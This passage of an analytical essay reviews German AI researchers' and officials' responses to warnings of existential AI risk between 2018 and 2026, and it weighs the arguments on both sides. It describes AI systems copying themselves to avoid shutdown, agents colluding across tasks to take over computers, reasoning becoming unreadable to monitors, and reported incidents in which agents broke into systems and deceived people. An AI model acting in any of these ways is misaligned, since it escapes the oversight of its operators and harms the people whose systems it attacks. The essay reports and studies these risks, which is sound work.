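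Kersting also made the distraction claim. He feared that the open letters had led people to discuss a possible AGI as if it mattered as much as climate change, and that this served as a smokescreen. He found it odd that Elon Musk had wanted a six-month pause and then had his own system when the six months were up. Kersting disclosed that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. He supported regulation and even thought that German law might forbid creating AGI because it forbids human cloning, though he said he would like to hear what lawyers thought. The cloning ban is about human embryos and almost certainly does not cover software.

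Marcus Liwicki of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, who was on the same panel, reported that Jürgen Schmidhuber, the German pioneer of neural networks, expected a super-AI by 2040. Liwicki did not believe it, because he thought the assumptions behind such forecasts had already failed and the energy needs were too great. This second-hand account of Schmidhuber's forecast concerns only capability, so it doesn't show whether he thinks such a system would be dangerous.

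The ethicist Jessica Heesen of the University of Tübingen objected to the part of the argument about an AI's goals. In the scenario she discussed, someone asks an AI for a remedy for lung cancer and it kills everybody, because without people there is no lung cancer. She called this completely unrealistic and a matter for science fiction. But she also said that AI systems already have some autonomy and can get out of control, for instance through feedback loops, and she wanted engineers to treat this as a question of product safety. That approach works for products that a manufacturer can test before sale and recall afterwards, but the warnings are about an AI that nobody can recall.

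Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen, who had signed the pause letter, agreed with Kersting that AGI was a long way off and that other problems were much more urgent. He still concluded that research that aims to create AGI today "should be banned", roughly as Germany treats human cloning. He thought society was nowhere near ready to handle AGI responsibly. He saw no technical reason why development should stop once a system matched humans, and he would then worry greatly about loss of control, since intelligence can defeat many safeguards.

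Hoos compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which we should take seriously before we find an asteroid that will hit us in three years. Kersting answered that nobody discusses asteroids on a level with climate change. Hoos accepted this. He wanted some researchers to work on the risks of AGI, as some people at NASA work on asteroids, without the subject dominating public debate. The two men therefore agreed about how close AGI was but disagreed about what a distant danger requires of us now. Saying that the danger was remote was never a complete answer to the warnings, because one also has to say how long the preparations would take.

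Hoos named two signs that would make him think AGI was closer: a machine that convincingly passes the Turing test and a car that drives itself anywhere. In December 2023 he thought both were far away, but there has since been progress on each. In 2025 Jones and Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a Turing test. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though not yet everywhere.

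### What the Humboldt professors asked for

Two months before that briefing, on 27 and 28 September 2023, the Humboldt professors for AI had met in Aachen. Alexander von Humboldt-Stiftung's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023) contains the text that those present adopted unanimously. They asked the government to:

1. fund AI research in a broad sense, including cognitive science, the natural and social sciences and ethics;
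2. secure Germany's technological independence in AI, with national and EU spending to match investment in the United States and China;
3. build large computing and data centres specifically for AI, because extending the existing supercomputers would not do;
4. go on funding Humboldt professorships in AI, and attract more varied candidates, especially non-Germans;
5. pay for AI projects that the European Research Council has judged worthy of a grant but cannot afford, as long as the researchers spend the money in Germany;
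6. set up a body, such as a standing committee at the level of a minister or state secretary, through which more AI researchers can influence policy;
7. take advice from the Humboldt professors themselves.

Catastrophic risk does not appear, and neither does safety. Ethics appears once, as a discipline to fund.

We cannot infer from this that the signatories thought the risk absurd, because the recommendations are mostly a request for money, and people who ask for money do not list everything they believe. Hoos had signed the pause letter in March and would demand a ban on AGI research in December, but the text he signed in between mentions neither. We can infer that some twenty leading researchers had the government's attention six months after the pause letter and chose to use it for other things. The sixth recommendation would have been a natural place to ask for advice on dangerous systems,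 but they asked only for more researchers to have influence.

Hoos told FAU that he hoped the recommendations would help the government use its money efficiently, "to avoid slipping further behind China and the USA". Matching the spending of two countries that are racing each other fits badly with a pause. Hoos might reply that this depends on what the money buys, since at the December briefing he called for smaller systems that learn from less but better data. The professors also had a personal interest in the fourth and seventh recommendations. According to Hochschild (2023), in *AI*, the federal research ministry funds the award with up to five million euros for each professor.

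Kersting's main request in December was similar to the third recommendation. He wanted a place in Europe where researchers could build open models, perhaps large ones, and keep them in public hands. He wanted this mainly to have a say in the technology, but he added that researchers could learn how such models work by testing them. That would also help with safety, although he did not present it as a safety measure.

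### Does the argument need two meanings of "intelligence"?

Vincent Müller was one of the initiators of the Aachen recommendations. He had known the debate about superintelligence for years. A survey of experts that he conducted with Nick Bostrom is the source of a much-cited estimate that AI has a 50 per cent chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040 to 2050. He was working in Eindhoven and Leeds, before his move to Germany, when he and Cannon published their objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises and a conclusion:

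- Singularity claim: AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: an agent can combine any degree of intelligence with any goal whatever.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that the standard argument for existential risk is invalid because its two premises are true only if they use "intelligence" in different senses. The singularity claim, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities and more of each. The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find good means to a given end.

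Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. They reason that people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a being far more intelligent than us should be able to do so too. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand might realize there are better things to do.

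If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the singularity claim. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess machine would have to recognize that more computing power or a dead opponent would help it win. The paper compares a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would have to think like the general, and it should then be able to question its goals.

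Müller and Cannon's best example is "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary superintelligent version of the program AlphaGo. In the usual scenarios it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, replied within a few months. Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine can consider changing its goal but has no reason to do so. A machine built to make paperclips might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it can compare the two only by how many paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would normally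 mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

Häggström treats the Go machine the same way. If "utility" means games won, the statement that killing all humans has negative utility is false for that machine, and intelligence includes not believing false things. On this view, all the reasoning in the scenario is instrumental, including the reasoning about goals, so one meaning of "intelligence" is enough for both premises.

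Häggström admits a serious gap in his reply. It fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and whoever knows them is bound to act on them, because the machine would then presumably stop making paperclips. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also concedes that the reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. But he doubts that the Tall Order holds, and uncertainty about it lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it. Someone who gave it an even chance, and who believed that a machine following objective morality would spare us, would halve their estimate. Häggström's own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is around 10 per cent.

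Häggström's argument is stronger. Being able to reflect on a goal does not guarantee choosing a kind one, and many intelligent people have thought carefully about cruel aims and kept them. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they add that it might not involve harming anyone. By their own account, then, a machine that reflects on ethics is not obviously safe. The warnings also require only that some powerful systems have harmful goals, which is a weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis. They could be right even if many other combinations of goals and intelligence were impossible. The likelihood of harmful goals depends on how developers train the systems, and experiments on deceptive models are a better guide to it than any definition of intelligence.

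Müller and Cannon qualify their main conclusion, saying that they could well be wrong and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, if people design or use it badly. In terms of the four steps, they reject the usual argument for the goals step but still accept much of the danger.

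DFKI in Kaiserslautern, under its managing director Andreas Dengel, has drawn much the same distinction in different words. It describes intelligence as the ability to find the best solution for a given goal, and wisdom as the ability to judge whether the goal is the right one. It concludes that people have to give machines enough orientation and feedback. If machines do have intelligence without wisdom in this sense, we cannot count on them to correct a bad goal by themselves, as those who warn of existential risk have been saying.

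### Industry money, robots and closed laboratories

The large institutes' ties to industry are open and well documented. In an editorial for a magazine published by DFKI, Krüger describes a cycle in which science provides ideas and business scales them up, so that AI becomes a "transformator" for Germany instead of an end in itself. People who find the institutes' reaction to the warnings too relaxed often attribute it to their circumstances, most obviously industrial money. But they are inferring that these ties made anyone sceptical, and the evidence is mixed. The ministry that pays for the Humboldt professorships also funded the project on uncontrollable AI that ITAS ran in Karlsruhe. Hoos and Müller hold the same kind of publicly funded chair and came to different conclusions. The heads of American companies with far more money at stake signed the extinction statement.

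Germany's strength in robotics and industrial AI probably explains more. taz's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* quotes Björn Ommer of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, who advises against chasing the largest language models and prefers physical and industrial AI, where he thinks Germany can create value. The government has signed a declaration of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia that is mainly about models for industry, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz says he also wants European frontier models. It is a plausible inference that people who work with robots find superintelligence hard to believe in because they see every day how difficult it is for robots to pick things up. Kersting said as much when he mentioned the great respect that roboticists have for grasping. But this experience may be a poor guide to software, which can do harm without handling physical objects. In the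 summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke into another company's computers.

Germany also does very little frontier development. The United States leads in large language models, with China close behind, and taz reports that Europe lacks the venture capital and data to catch up. Hoos complained at the December briefing that a few global companies were doing more and more of the leading research behind closed doors, so outsiders could not answer legitimate questions about it. This distance may have encouraged disbelief, though this is again an inference. For example, journalists at the briefing asked about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI method that was supposed to be better at mathematics. Kersting called it the next nice sales hit and refused to discuss an algorithm when all he knew about it was the two symbols in its name. Hoos said he would consider it "marketing hot air" until someone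 showed him what it could do. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had continued the project under the name Strawberry, and that September the company released its first reasoning model, which was much better at mathematics than its predecessors. Hoos was right to ask for evidence, which only OpenAI had in 2023.

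## Researchers in Germany who endorsed the warnings

Hoos had signed the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, which was stronger than the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety lists him and seven other AI scientists at German universities among the signatories.

| Signatory | University | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Sven Behnke | Bonn | autonomous robots |
| Hector Geffner | RWTH Aachen | automated planning |
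| Holger Hoos | RWTH Aachen | automated design of algorithms |
| Frank Hutter | Freiburg | automated machine learning |
| André Platzer | Karlsruhe (KIT) | mathematical proofs that control software is safe |
| Ansgar Steland | RWTH Aachen | statistics |
| Abhinav Valada | Freiburg | robot learning |
| Joachim Weickert | Saarland | mathematical image processing |

The count of eight is a minimum, since people can still sign. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, so they are more reliable than those on the first version of the pause letter, some of which were forged.

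Behnke and Valada signed even though they build robots. Kersting suggested that daily trouble with robots makes people doubt superintelligence.

We know much less about why the eight signed, because the statement gives no reasons. Even someone who fears only deliberate misuse could sign it. We also can't tell from a signature how likely or how near the signatory thinks the danger is. Hoos signed seven months before he told journalists that other problems were much more urgent than AGI, so his signature alone would probably make him seem more alarmed than he was.

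Geffner, Hoos and Platzer all hold Humboldt professorships, and Hochschild reports that Platzer represented KIT at the meeting in Aachen. At least two people who had signed the extinction statement in May therefore helped to adopt the Humboldt professors' recommendations in September, which do not mention safety. These signatories evidently did not think the risk absurd, so the omission does not show that everyone who adopted the text dismissed it.

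Seven more signatories at German institutions appear under "other notable figures". They include the computer scientist Stefan Tai of TU Berlin, Martin Lercher of Düsseldorf, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey and the philosopher Huw Price, an emeritus professor in Bonn. Götz Neuneck, a physicist who works on arms control, signed as co-chair of the Federation of German Scientists. Nuclear physicists founded the federation in 1959, two years after eighteen of them publicly refused to help build or test nuclear weapons. AlgorithmWatch traces the concern with extinction to longtermism, but Neuneck could draw on an older German tradition of scientists warning the public about their own field.

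Torsten Reil, co-head of the Munich company Helsing, also signed. Helsing sells AI for military use, so his signature will not reassure people who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the technology's power.

When the statement came out, Charlotte Siegmann, a co-founder of KIRA, told The Decoder why she supported it. She conceded that talk of AI ending humanity can sound like science fiction, but cited misuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling present and future systems. Only the last is the loss-of-control argument. Critics in Weizenbaum's tradition also worry about the others, which are things people do wrong with technology.

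### Hutter and the paper in *Science*

Hutter also co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which the journal *Science* published on 20 May 2024, the day before the AI summit in Seoul. His 24 co-authors included Hinton, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and he was the only one of the 25 working in Germany. Co-writing the paper is better evidence of what he believes than his signature, because an author takes responsibility for its argument.

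According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the 25 authors think governments must take seriously that AI could outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next. Such systems could gain people's trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers to reach goals nobody wants. They might copy themselves across servers around the world so that nobody could stop them. In a war, they could use weapons on their own, including biological ones. The authors see "a very real chance" that unchecked development ends in large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", wording that an author who expects people to survive without power could also accept.

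The paper called for governments to set up expert bodies that can act quickly, with far more money than planned. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of 10 million dollars a year at the time, while the Food and Drug Administration had 6.7 billion. The paper also called for each developer to present a "safety case", a documented argument that its system cannot cause harm, as aircraft manufacturers do. This puts the burden of proof on the company. For exceptionally capable systems, the paper recommended that governments be ready to license development, limit what the systems may do alone, and halt the work if worrying abilities appear.

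The most useful proposal for the German debate is that strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows. Hoos and Kersting both thought AGI was distant but disagreed about how much to prepare for it, and a trigger of this kind would let them support the same rules without settling that disagreement. Kersting, who does not expect to see AGI in his lifetime, could accept strict rules for it because he would not expect them to apply until after his death. It would be difficult to measure capabilities reliably enough to set the trigger, and to notice in time that a system has passed it.

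"We need more research on AI, not less", Hutter said in the Oxford announcement, but he wanted it to concentrate on making the technology safe, which he called the most important research challenge of our time. He hoped that the right regulation would give companies an economic reason to move resources from making their strongest systems stronger to making them safer. For universities, he wanted more public money for trustworthy AI and few obstacles to research on less capable open-source systems. Like the Humboldt professors, he was asking for money for his own profession, but he had a case if he and his co-authors were roughly right in estimating that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications deal with safety.

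He and Kersting both favour regulation, public research and open models that academics can study, but they disagree about whether the most capable systems need special restrictions.

Germans who work abroad are harder to count, since lists of signatories give employers, not nationalities. Jan Brauner, of Oxford, and Sören Mindermann, of Oxford and the Mila institute in Montreal, both seem to be German. They co-authored the *Science* paper and handled its press interviews. Jan Leike, who studied in Freiburg, signed the extinction statement as head of an alignment team at OpenAI. A year later he resigned and wrote publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. Almost nobody working in Germany had such direct knowledge of a frontier laboratory.

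### More names, milder demands

More academics in Germany were willing to support limits on AI when the text did not mention extinction. *Individual Signatories*, the list for the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, includes at least a dozen current or retired professors at German universities. Katharina Morik may be the most influential of them. She held the chair for artificial intelligence in Dortmund and co-founded the Lamarr Institute, a publicly funded centre for machine learning in which Fraunhofer institutes take part, so the call had at least one supporter with ties to the large research institutes. Other signatories from computer science include Gerard de Melo in Potsdam, Marco Caccamo in Munich, Siegfried Stiehl in Hamburg and Martin Mauve, who directs the centre for AI and data science in Düsseldorf. Professors of law, Slavic studies and anthropology also signed.

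Lercher and Price signed both texts. Price is listed under Bonn in 2023 and Cambridge in 2025, so he counts as a researcher in Germany only by the 2023 list.

*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) warns of escalating risks, from engineered pandemics to large-scale disinformation. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund who has worked on arms control for decades, could have signed solely because of the proposed limit on AI in nuclear command. The call shows that professors in several fields wanted binding international rules, but it is very little evidence of how many expect a loss of control.

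The largest group of German academics to support such demands is the more than 150 professors who signed an appeal by the campaign group PauseAI for the 2026 AI summit in Delhi. Berliner Zeitung reports in one sentence that they demanded red lines and binding safety standards. It doesn't give their names or disciplines, so we cannot tell from its report how many of them work on AI. Germany has roughly 50,000 professors, so 150 is about 0.3 per cent, though PauseAI presumably did not ask them all.

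Their demands do not amount to endorsing an extinction claim, since a professor can want binding safety standards for AI, as for lifts, simply to prevent accidents. PauseAI Germany itself asks for much more in *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register. The group demands a ban under international law on developing superintelligence, which states could lift on the same conditions as in the Statement on Superintelligence. An authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve training runs above a technical threshold, independent testers would examine systems before release, and states would verify each other's compliance.

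Signing the appeal did not commit a professor to this programme. Campaigners often ask for less than they want to get more signatures. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, part of the group's international campaign, also made a fairly modest request. It called for mandatory, independent safety evaluations because the commitments at earlier summits had been voluntary and vague.

### Hagendorff's route to loss of control

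Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart was much more direct. He studies the ethics and safety of AI and has run experiments on deception by language models. On 14 September 2026 Deutschlandfunk reported his view that AI could wipe out humanity. The extinction claim appears in the broadcaster's headline, while the explanation it attributes to him describes how people could lose control of AI.

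Hagendorff describes a situation in which a large number of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are connected in a swarm with internet access, and the people or programs meant to monitor them fail to do so. He adds that monitoring is getting harder. Until now, models have written out their reasoning in readable English, so an overseer could look for signs of a harmful plan. If models reason in internal numerical states instead, the overseer has no text to read. Written reasoning was never a perfect safeguard, because it can leave out what actually led to an answer, but losing it would remove one of the easiest checks available.

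Surprisingly, he calls alignment "extremely successful", except in systems of several agents that set and pursue their own goals. The exception makes sense because a group of agents can do something that none of them would do alone. For example, one agent might collect passwords for what it takes to be a security test and pass them to another, which has orders to speed up a calculation and uses the passwords to take over computers. Each task seems harmless to the agent doing it, and checking the agents one at a time might reveal nothing.

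"Extremely successful" still seems too strong. In the same report, Deutschlandfunk mentions several recent incidents where AI systems broke into other organisations' computers and deliberately deceived people about their aims to complete tasks. Hagendorff might reply that single models usually do what people want, and that the failures are rare or come from agents working together. But his own route requires only one failure that monitoring misses, and a low failure rate is less reassuring when companies run very many agents.

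Hagendorff also thinks AI systems must learn to weigh moral considerations as people do, and as quickly as they become more powerful. Müller and Cannon had argued that a machine with general intelligence should be able to question its goals. Hagendorff evidently does not expect good goals to come with intelligence, and wants developers to teach them.

Hagendorff does not explain how loss of control would lead to extinction. The *Science* paper goes a little further by naming the weapons such systems might use. Still, his position shows that at least one researcher in Germany endorsed more than vague appeals, since he names conditions that others can check and engineers can work on each of them.

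Early in October 2026, about 300 experts from 27 countries proposed measures that closely match two of his conditions. Kleine Zeitung's *Forscher international fordern strengere Regulierung von KI* describes their open letter, which followed a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, including one on the platform Hugging Face. The experts want developers' test environments for models to be physically separated from the internet by default, and they want international standards for such tests. They also demand independent risk checks of new models and a duty to report any AI application that gets out of control. They consider voluntary promises, such as those Donald Trump had agreed with technology companies, insufficient.

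Separating test systems from the internet would remove one of Hagendorff's conditions during testing, but not after a company starts selling a model designed to work online. Independent checks and reporting would help when a company's own monitoring fails. None of the reported demands would keep the models' reasoning readable.

The letter warns of further cyberattacks and greater damage to critical infrastructure. Kleine Zeitung mentions separately that some researchers fear human extinction. The newspaper names only Bengio and Hinton among the 300 signatories, so its report does not show how many of the 300 work in Germany.

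### Did most researchers dismiss the warnings?

There seems to be no representative survey of AI researchers' views on existential risk in Germany. The claim that most of them dismissed it therefore rests on public statements, mostly made in passing. These statements are a poor sample, because editors like clear opinions and many researchers prefer not to comment on subjects outside their own work.

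Rehm, Krüger, von Stryk and Kersting, four prominent people in German AI research, publicly dismissed the danger or played it down, while eight AI scientists in Germany signed the extinction statement. This comparison does not prove that believers were in the majority, because a longer search could find more sceptics and signing a sentence takes less effort than giving an interview. But it is a reason to doubt that most researchers were sceptics.

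Most AI researchers in Germany did not publicly endorse the warnings. The federal government set out in 2018 to create 100 additional AI professorships, and there were already many before that, so eight signatories are a small minority of the professors alone. However, not signing the statement does not show that a researcher disbelieved it. Some never saw it. Others may have agreed with it but not wanted to sign alongside Sam Altman, or thought that professors should not sign open letters.

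An international survey gives some idea of how many AI researchers may share the concern without saying so publicly. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, an American research group, surveyed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 per cent of those contacted, or 2,778 people, took part. Katja Grace and her colleagues published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace also signed the extinction statement.

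The survey put the question about extinction in three versions, each to a different group of respondents:

- How likely is it that future advances in AI cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity? The median answer was 5 per cent.
- How likely is that outcome as a result of people's inability to control advanced AI? The median was 10 per cent.
- How likely is it that advances in AI cause that outcome within the next 100 years? The median was again 5 per cent.

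Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

These estimates are uncertain. The median for a disaster caused by loss of control of AI was twice the median for any disaster caused by AI, although the first is included in the second and so cannot be more likely. Mentioning control probably brought a vivid story to mind. The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. The share who answered 10 per cent or more was 38 per cent, but it would fall to about 6 per cent if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, and rise to about 91 per cent if they would all have answered 10 per cent or more. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we cannot tell from the survey alone where the true share lies between them.

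The results also can't be applied directly to Germany. Many of the people who publish at these conferences work in the United States or China, often close to frontier development, and German researchers may well be more sceptical. But a median researcher in the survey could give a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, never sign a public statement, and honestly tell a reporter that she did not expect a catastrophe. Anyone counting public statements would think she had dismissed the warnings. Nobody knows how many German professors are in her position, although a short anonymous questionnaire to a few hundred of them would give a good indication.

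## Federal policy from the 2018 AI strategy to the Delhi summit

Federal officials have written and said a good deal about AI since 2018, but very little about existential risk. From the first AI strategy to the Delhi summit of February 2026, governments under three chancellors treated AI mainly as a matter of competitiveness, technological independence and lawful use, and the danger they talked about most was falling behind.

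That position can make sense even to someone who takes the warnings seriously. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, told the digital committee in November 2023 that 73 per cent of large AI models were in the United States and 15 per cent came from China. If two countries produce 88 per cent of the models, Germany cannot prevent an uncontrollable system by building nothing itself. Its restraint would put it at a disadvantage and leave the risk about the same. But the same figures are a reason to want international rules, which Germany can influence more than it can an American laboratory. Germany's actions while other governments were negotiating such rules are therefore better evidence of official attitudes than ministers' speeches about innovation.

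### "Weak" AI as the subject of policy

The economics ministry sent the first AI strategy to the Bundestag on 15 November 2018. In it, the federal government divided AI researchers into two camps (Bundesregierung 2018). Proponents of "strong" AI hold that AI systems can match or surpass human intellectual skills, while proponents of "weak" AI use mathematics and computer science to solve particular practical problems. The government sided with "weak" AI because it wanted to use the technology for practical problems, and it listed five fields: automated proof, expert systems, pattern recognition (including machine learning), robotics, and human-machine interaction.

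The government therefore chose to focus on weak AI because it suited the strategy's purpose, without forecasting that strong AI was impossible or even remote. An industrial strategy can reasonably leave out a technology that does not exist, but "weak" is a misleading word for the AI this one covered. By the government's own definition, weak systems can optimise themselves, and its robotics field consists of "autonomous systems". A program that finds security holes in software better than any person would count as weak AI, and it could do a great deal of damage.

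Most of the strategy is about money and industry. The government set aside 500 million euros for 2019 and the following years and planned to spend about 3 billion by 2025. It expected business, research and the federal states to at least double that sum. It promised a network of at least twelve research centres, "AI trainers" who would reach 1,000 smaller companies a year, and 50 flagship projects for the environment and climate. Only one of the strategy's fourteen detailed aims concerns security. The government wanted IT systems that use AI to be secure enough to prevent manipulation, misuse and risks to public safety as far as possible, which mostly means protecting the systems from attackers. It updated the strategy two years later with the stated aim of strengthening Germany in international competition (Bundesregierung, 2020).

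The Bundestag had its own study commission on AI, made up of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. It held 94 meetings between 2018 and 2020 and produced a report of about 800 pages with 71 dissenting opinions. Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democratic member of parliament who both sat on the commission, reprinted passages from the report for trade union readers.

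The commission wrote that no existing AI system came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how near such systems could ever come, and that machines equal to people were very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on weak systems that were already in use or realistic within a few years. Its forecast implies that machines surpassing people in everything were even less likely, though the passage does not use the word "superintelligence".

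This was a conventional view in October 2020. OpenAI had released GPT-3 only a few months before, and ChatGPT was two years away. The commission did not define "the medium term", so we cannot say exactly when its forecast failed, if it has. But the forecast was about when such systems might arrive, not whether they would be safe, and it gave parliament a reason to revisit the question every year or two.

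Schröder also checked the report against the demands of his union, ver.di, and rated each demand red, yellow or green. He gave a green rating to the demand that AI be transparent and "demonstrably controllable at all times". Taken literally, this demand is as strict as anything in the later warnings, because nobody can demonstrate such control over the largest models. The commission admitted that people often find it hard to understand how AI systems behave.

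But the commission mainly had legal control in mind, where a person remains responsible and a judge can overturn the result. It concluded, for example, that a public authority may not let a learning system make a decision involving discretion as long as the system is a black box, because a court must be able to review the reasons. This kind of control works well against an unfair decision on benefits, but it depends on the people in charge still being able to switch the system off.

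### The Ethics Council on machines and reason

The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the government and the Bundestag, published its opinion on AI on 20 March 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter. The president of the Bundestag had asked for it in October 2020. According to *Humans and Machines* (2023), the English summary of "Mensch und Maschine", the council's members asked whether handing tasks to machines expands or reduces "human authorship", roughly people's ability to act for themselves and answer for what they do. They examined medicine, schools, public debate and public administration.

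The Council used three terms where the government had used two:

- Narrow AI simulates human abilities in one field to carry out particular tasks.
- Broad AI does so across many fields.
- Strong AI goes beyond even a perfect simulation of human thinking and has mental states, insight and emotions.

The Council regarded the difference between narrow and broad AI as one of degree, but thought strong AI would be a "qualitative leap". Much of the Council's philosophical chapter explains why machines have not made that leap. It argues that human reason requires judgement as well as information processing. Practical reason needs eight abilities, including empathy, impulse control and the ability to weigh conflicting values and justify moral judgements. These abilities depend on each other, on a living body and on a culture. Existing AI systems lack the understanding and intentions that judgement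 requires. The Council wrote that even if machines carry out "complex operations that change the world", they do so without intention and cannot bear moral or legal responsibility.

In a press release, the Council's deputy chairman, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, stressed that AI applications cannot replace human intelligence, responsibility and evaluation (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023). He began his press conference statement with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark, on whether a machine could think, that whatever one saw from the outside could never be the intention itself (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023).

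Like Rehak's similar argument about agency, all this does not answer the fear of superintelligence, though a German official could easily have read it as an answer. A system can do harm without having intentions, as Goethe's broom did. In the Council's terms, a superintelligence would be a very capable form of broad AI, which differs from today's systems only in degree.

The word "strong" made the confusion worse. The government used it in 2018 to mean having intellectual skills that match or exceed those of humans, while the Council used it to mean having a mind. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a network of experts that the government had promised in its 2018 strategy to develop further, traces the distinction to the 1980s, when strong AI was supposed to include consciousness and intention. The network rightly complains that the newer term, AGI, is so ambiguous that it inflates expectations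 and distorts public debate. The ambiguity can also make people expect too little of AI, because a reader who is told that machines will never be conscious may conclude that they will never be more capable than humans.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government invited 28 countries and the EU to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Volker Wissing (FDP), the minister for digital affairs and transport, attended with Benjamin Brake, his head of digital policy, who stood in for him at one point on the second day. Robert Habeck (Greens), the vice-chancellor and economics minister, represented Chancellor Olaf Scholz among the heads of government.

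Seven months after Rehm called the pause letter hype, the federal government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, from the most capable models. They did not mention extinction, but they treated loss of control as a real possibility, naming "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of substantial risks.

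What officials told the digital committee about the summit on 15 November is better evidence of the government's convictions than its signature under the joint declaration, whose wording diplomats had agreed in advance. Daniela Kluckert, Wissing's parliamentary state secretary, said that countries needed regulation but had to prevent a race to regulate, and should above all keep the opportunities of AI in view. Brake said the German side had worked hard beforehand to get opportunities onto the programme, because the British had concentrated so heavily on risks, including some that might lie much further in the future. The ministers got a session on opportunities, and the Germans used it to talk about health. Anna Christmann, who spoke for the economics ministry, added that Habeck had pushed for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the beginning. She called this "a clear line"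 of the whole government.

Parsa Marvi (SPD) asked what the government thought of the criticism from civil society that the declaration dealt mainly with distant risks and too little with present ones. This criticism was a mild version of the distraction claim, as it did not accuse anyone of distracting on purpose. Christmann replied that the focus on frontier AI was important, because more was still to come, but that governments also had to watch closely what current models were doing.

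None of these officials told the committee that the danger was imaginary. Brake came closest, but he spoke only about when it might arise. The first four members of parliament to speak, from the CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and FDP, asked about European models, cooperation with China, the influence of civil society, open-source software and whether the summit had talked enough about opportunities, but not about loss of control. After hearing the answer on opportunities, Maximilian Mordhorst (FDP) said it was nice that the government was so clear and unanimous.

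Wissing had been blunter at Bletchley. *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, a written question by Naujok, Benkstein and colleagues in the AfD parliamentary group, cites a newspaper report that he warned against a "competition for the strictest regulation", which would cause massive economic disadvantages. He was objecting to a remedy. He may also have doubted the danger, but the remark doesn't show that he did.

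The same AfD members cite another report that Germany had called for mandatory safety tests of AI models and failed to get them. Eight large technology companies agreed only to voluntary government tests. If the report is right, Germany wanted more at Bletchley than its talk of opportunities suggests, which makes what the government did later that month rather surprising.

### The joint paper with France and Italy

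The EU was then negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The European Commission had originally proposed to regulate AI by use, with stricter rules for riskier uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding duties for developers of foundation models, which are large models that many different products can build on. These duties would apply regardless of what customers later did with the models.

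Christmann explained the German position to the committee on 15 November. The government wanted to distinguish between developing a model and using it. The main rules of the Act would cover use, and developers would only have to be transparent and supply some general information. Three days later, Reuters reported that Germany, France and Italy had agreed on a joint paper that set this position out in more detail. The three governments proposed that:

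- the Act should regulate the application of AI and "not the technology as such", because that is where the inherent risks lie;
- developers of foundation models should be subject to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct;
- developers should publish model cards, which are documents that describe what a model can do and where its limits are;
- a European body could monitor whether they comply;
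- there should be no penalties at first, though the EU could introduce them later if companies broke the code.

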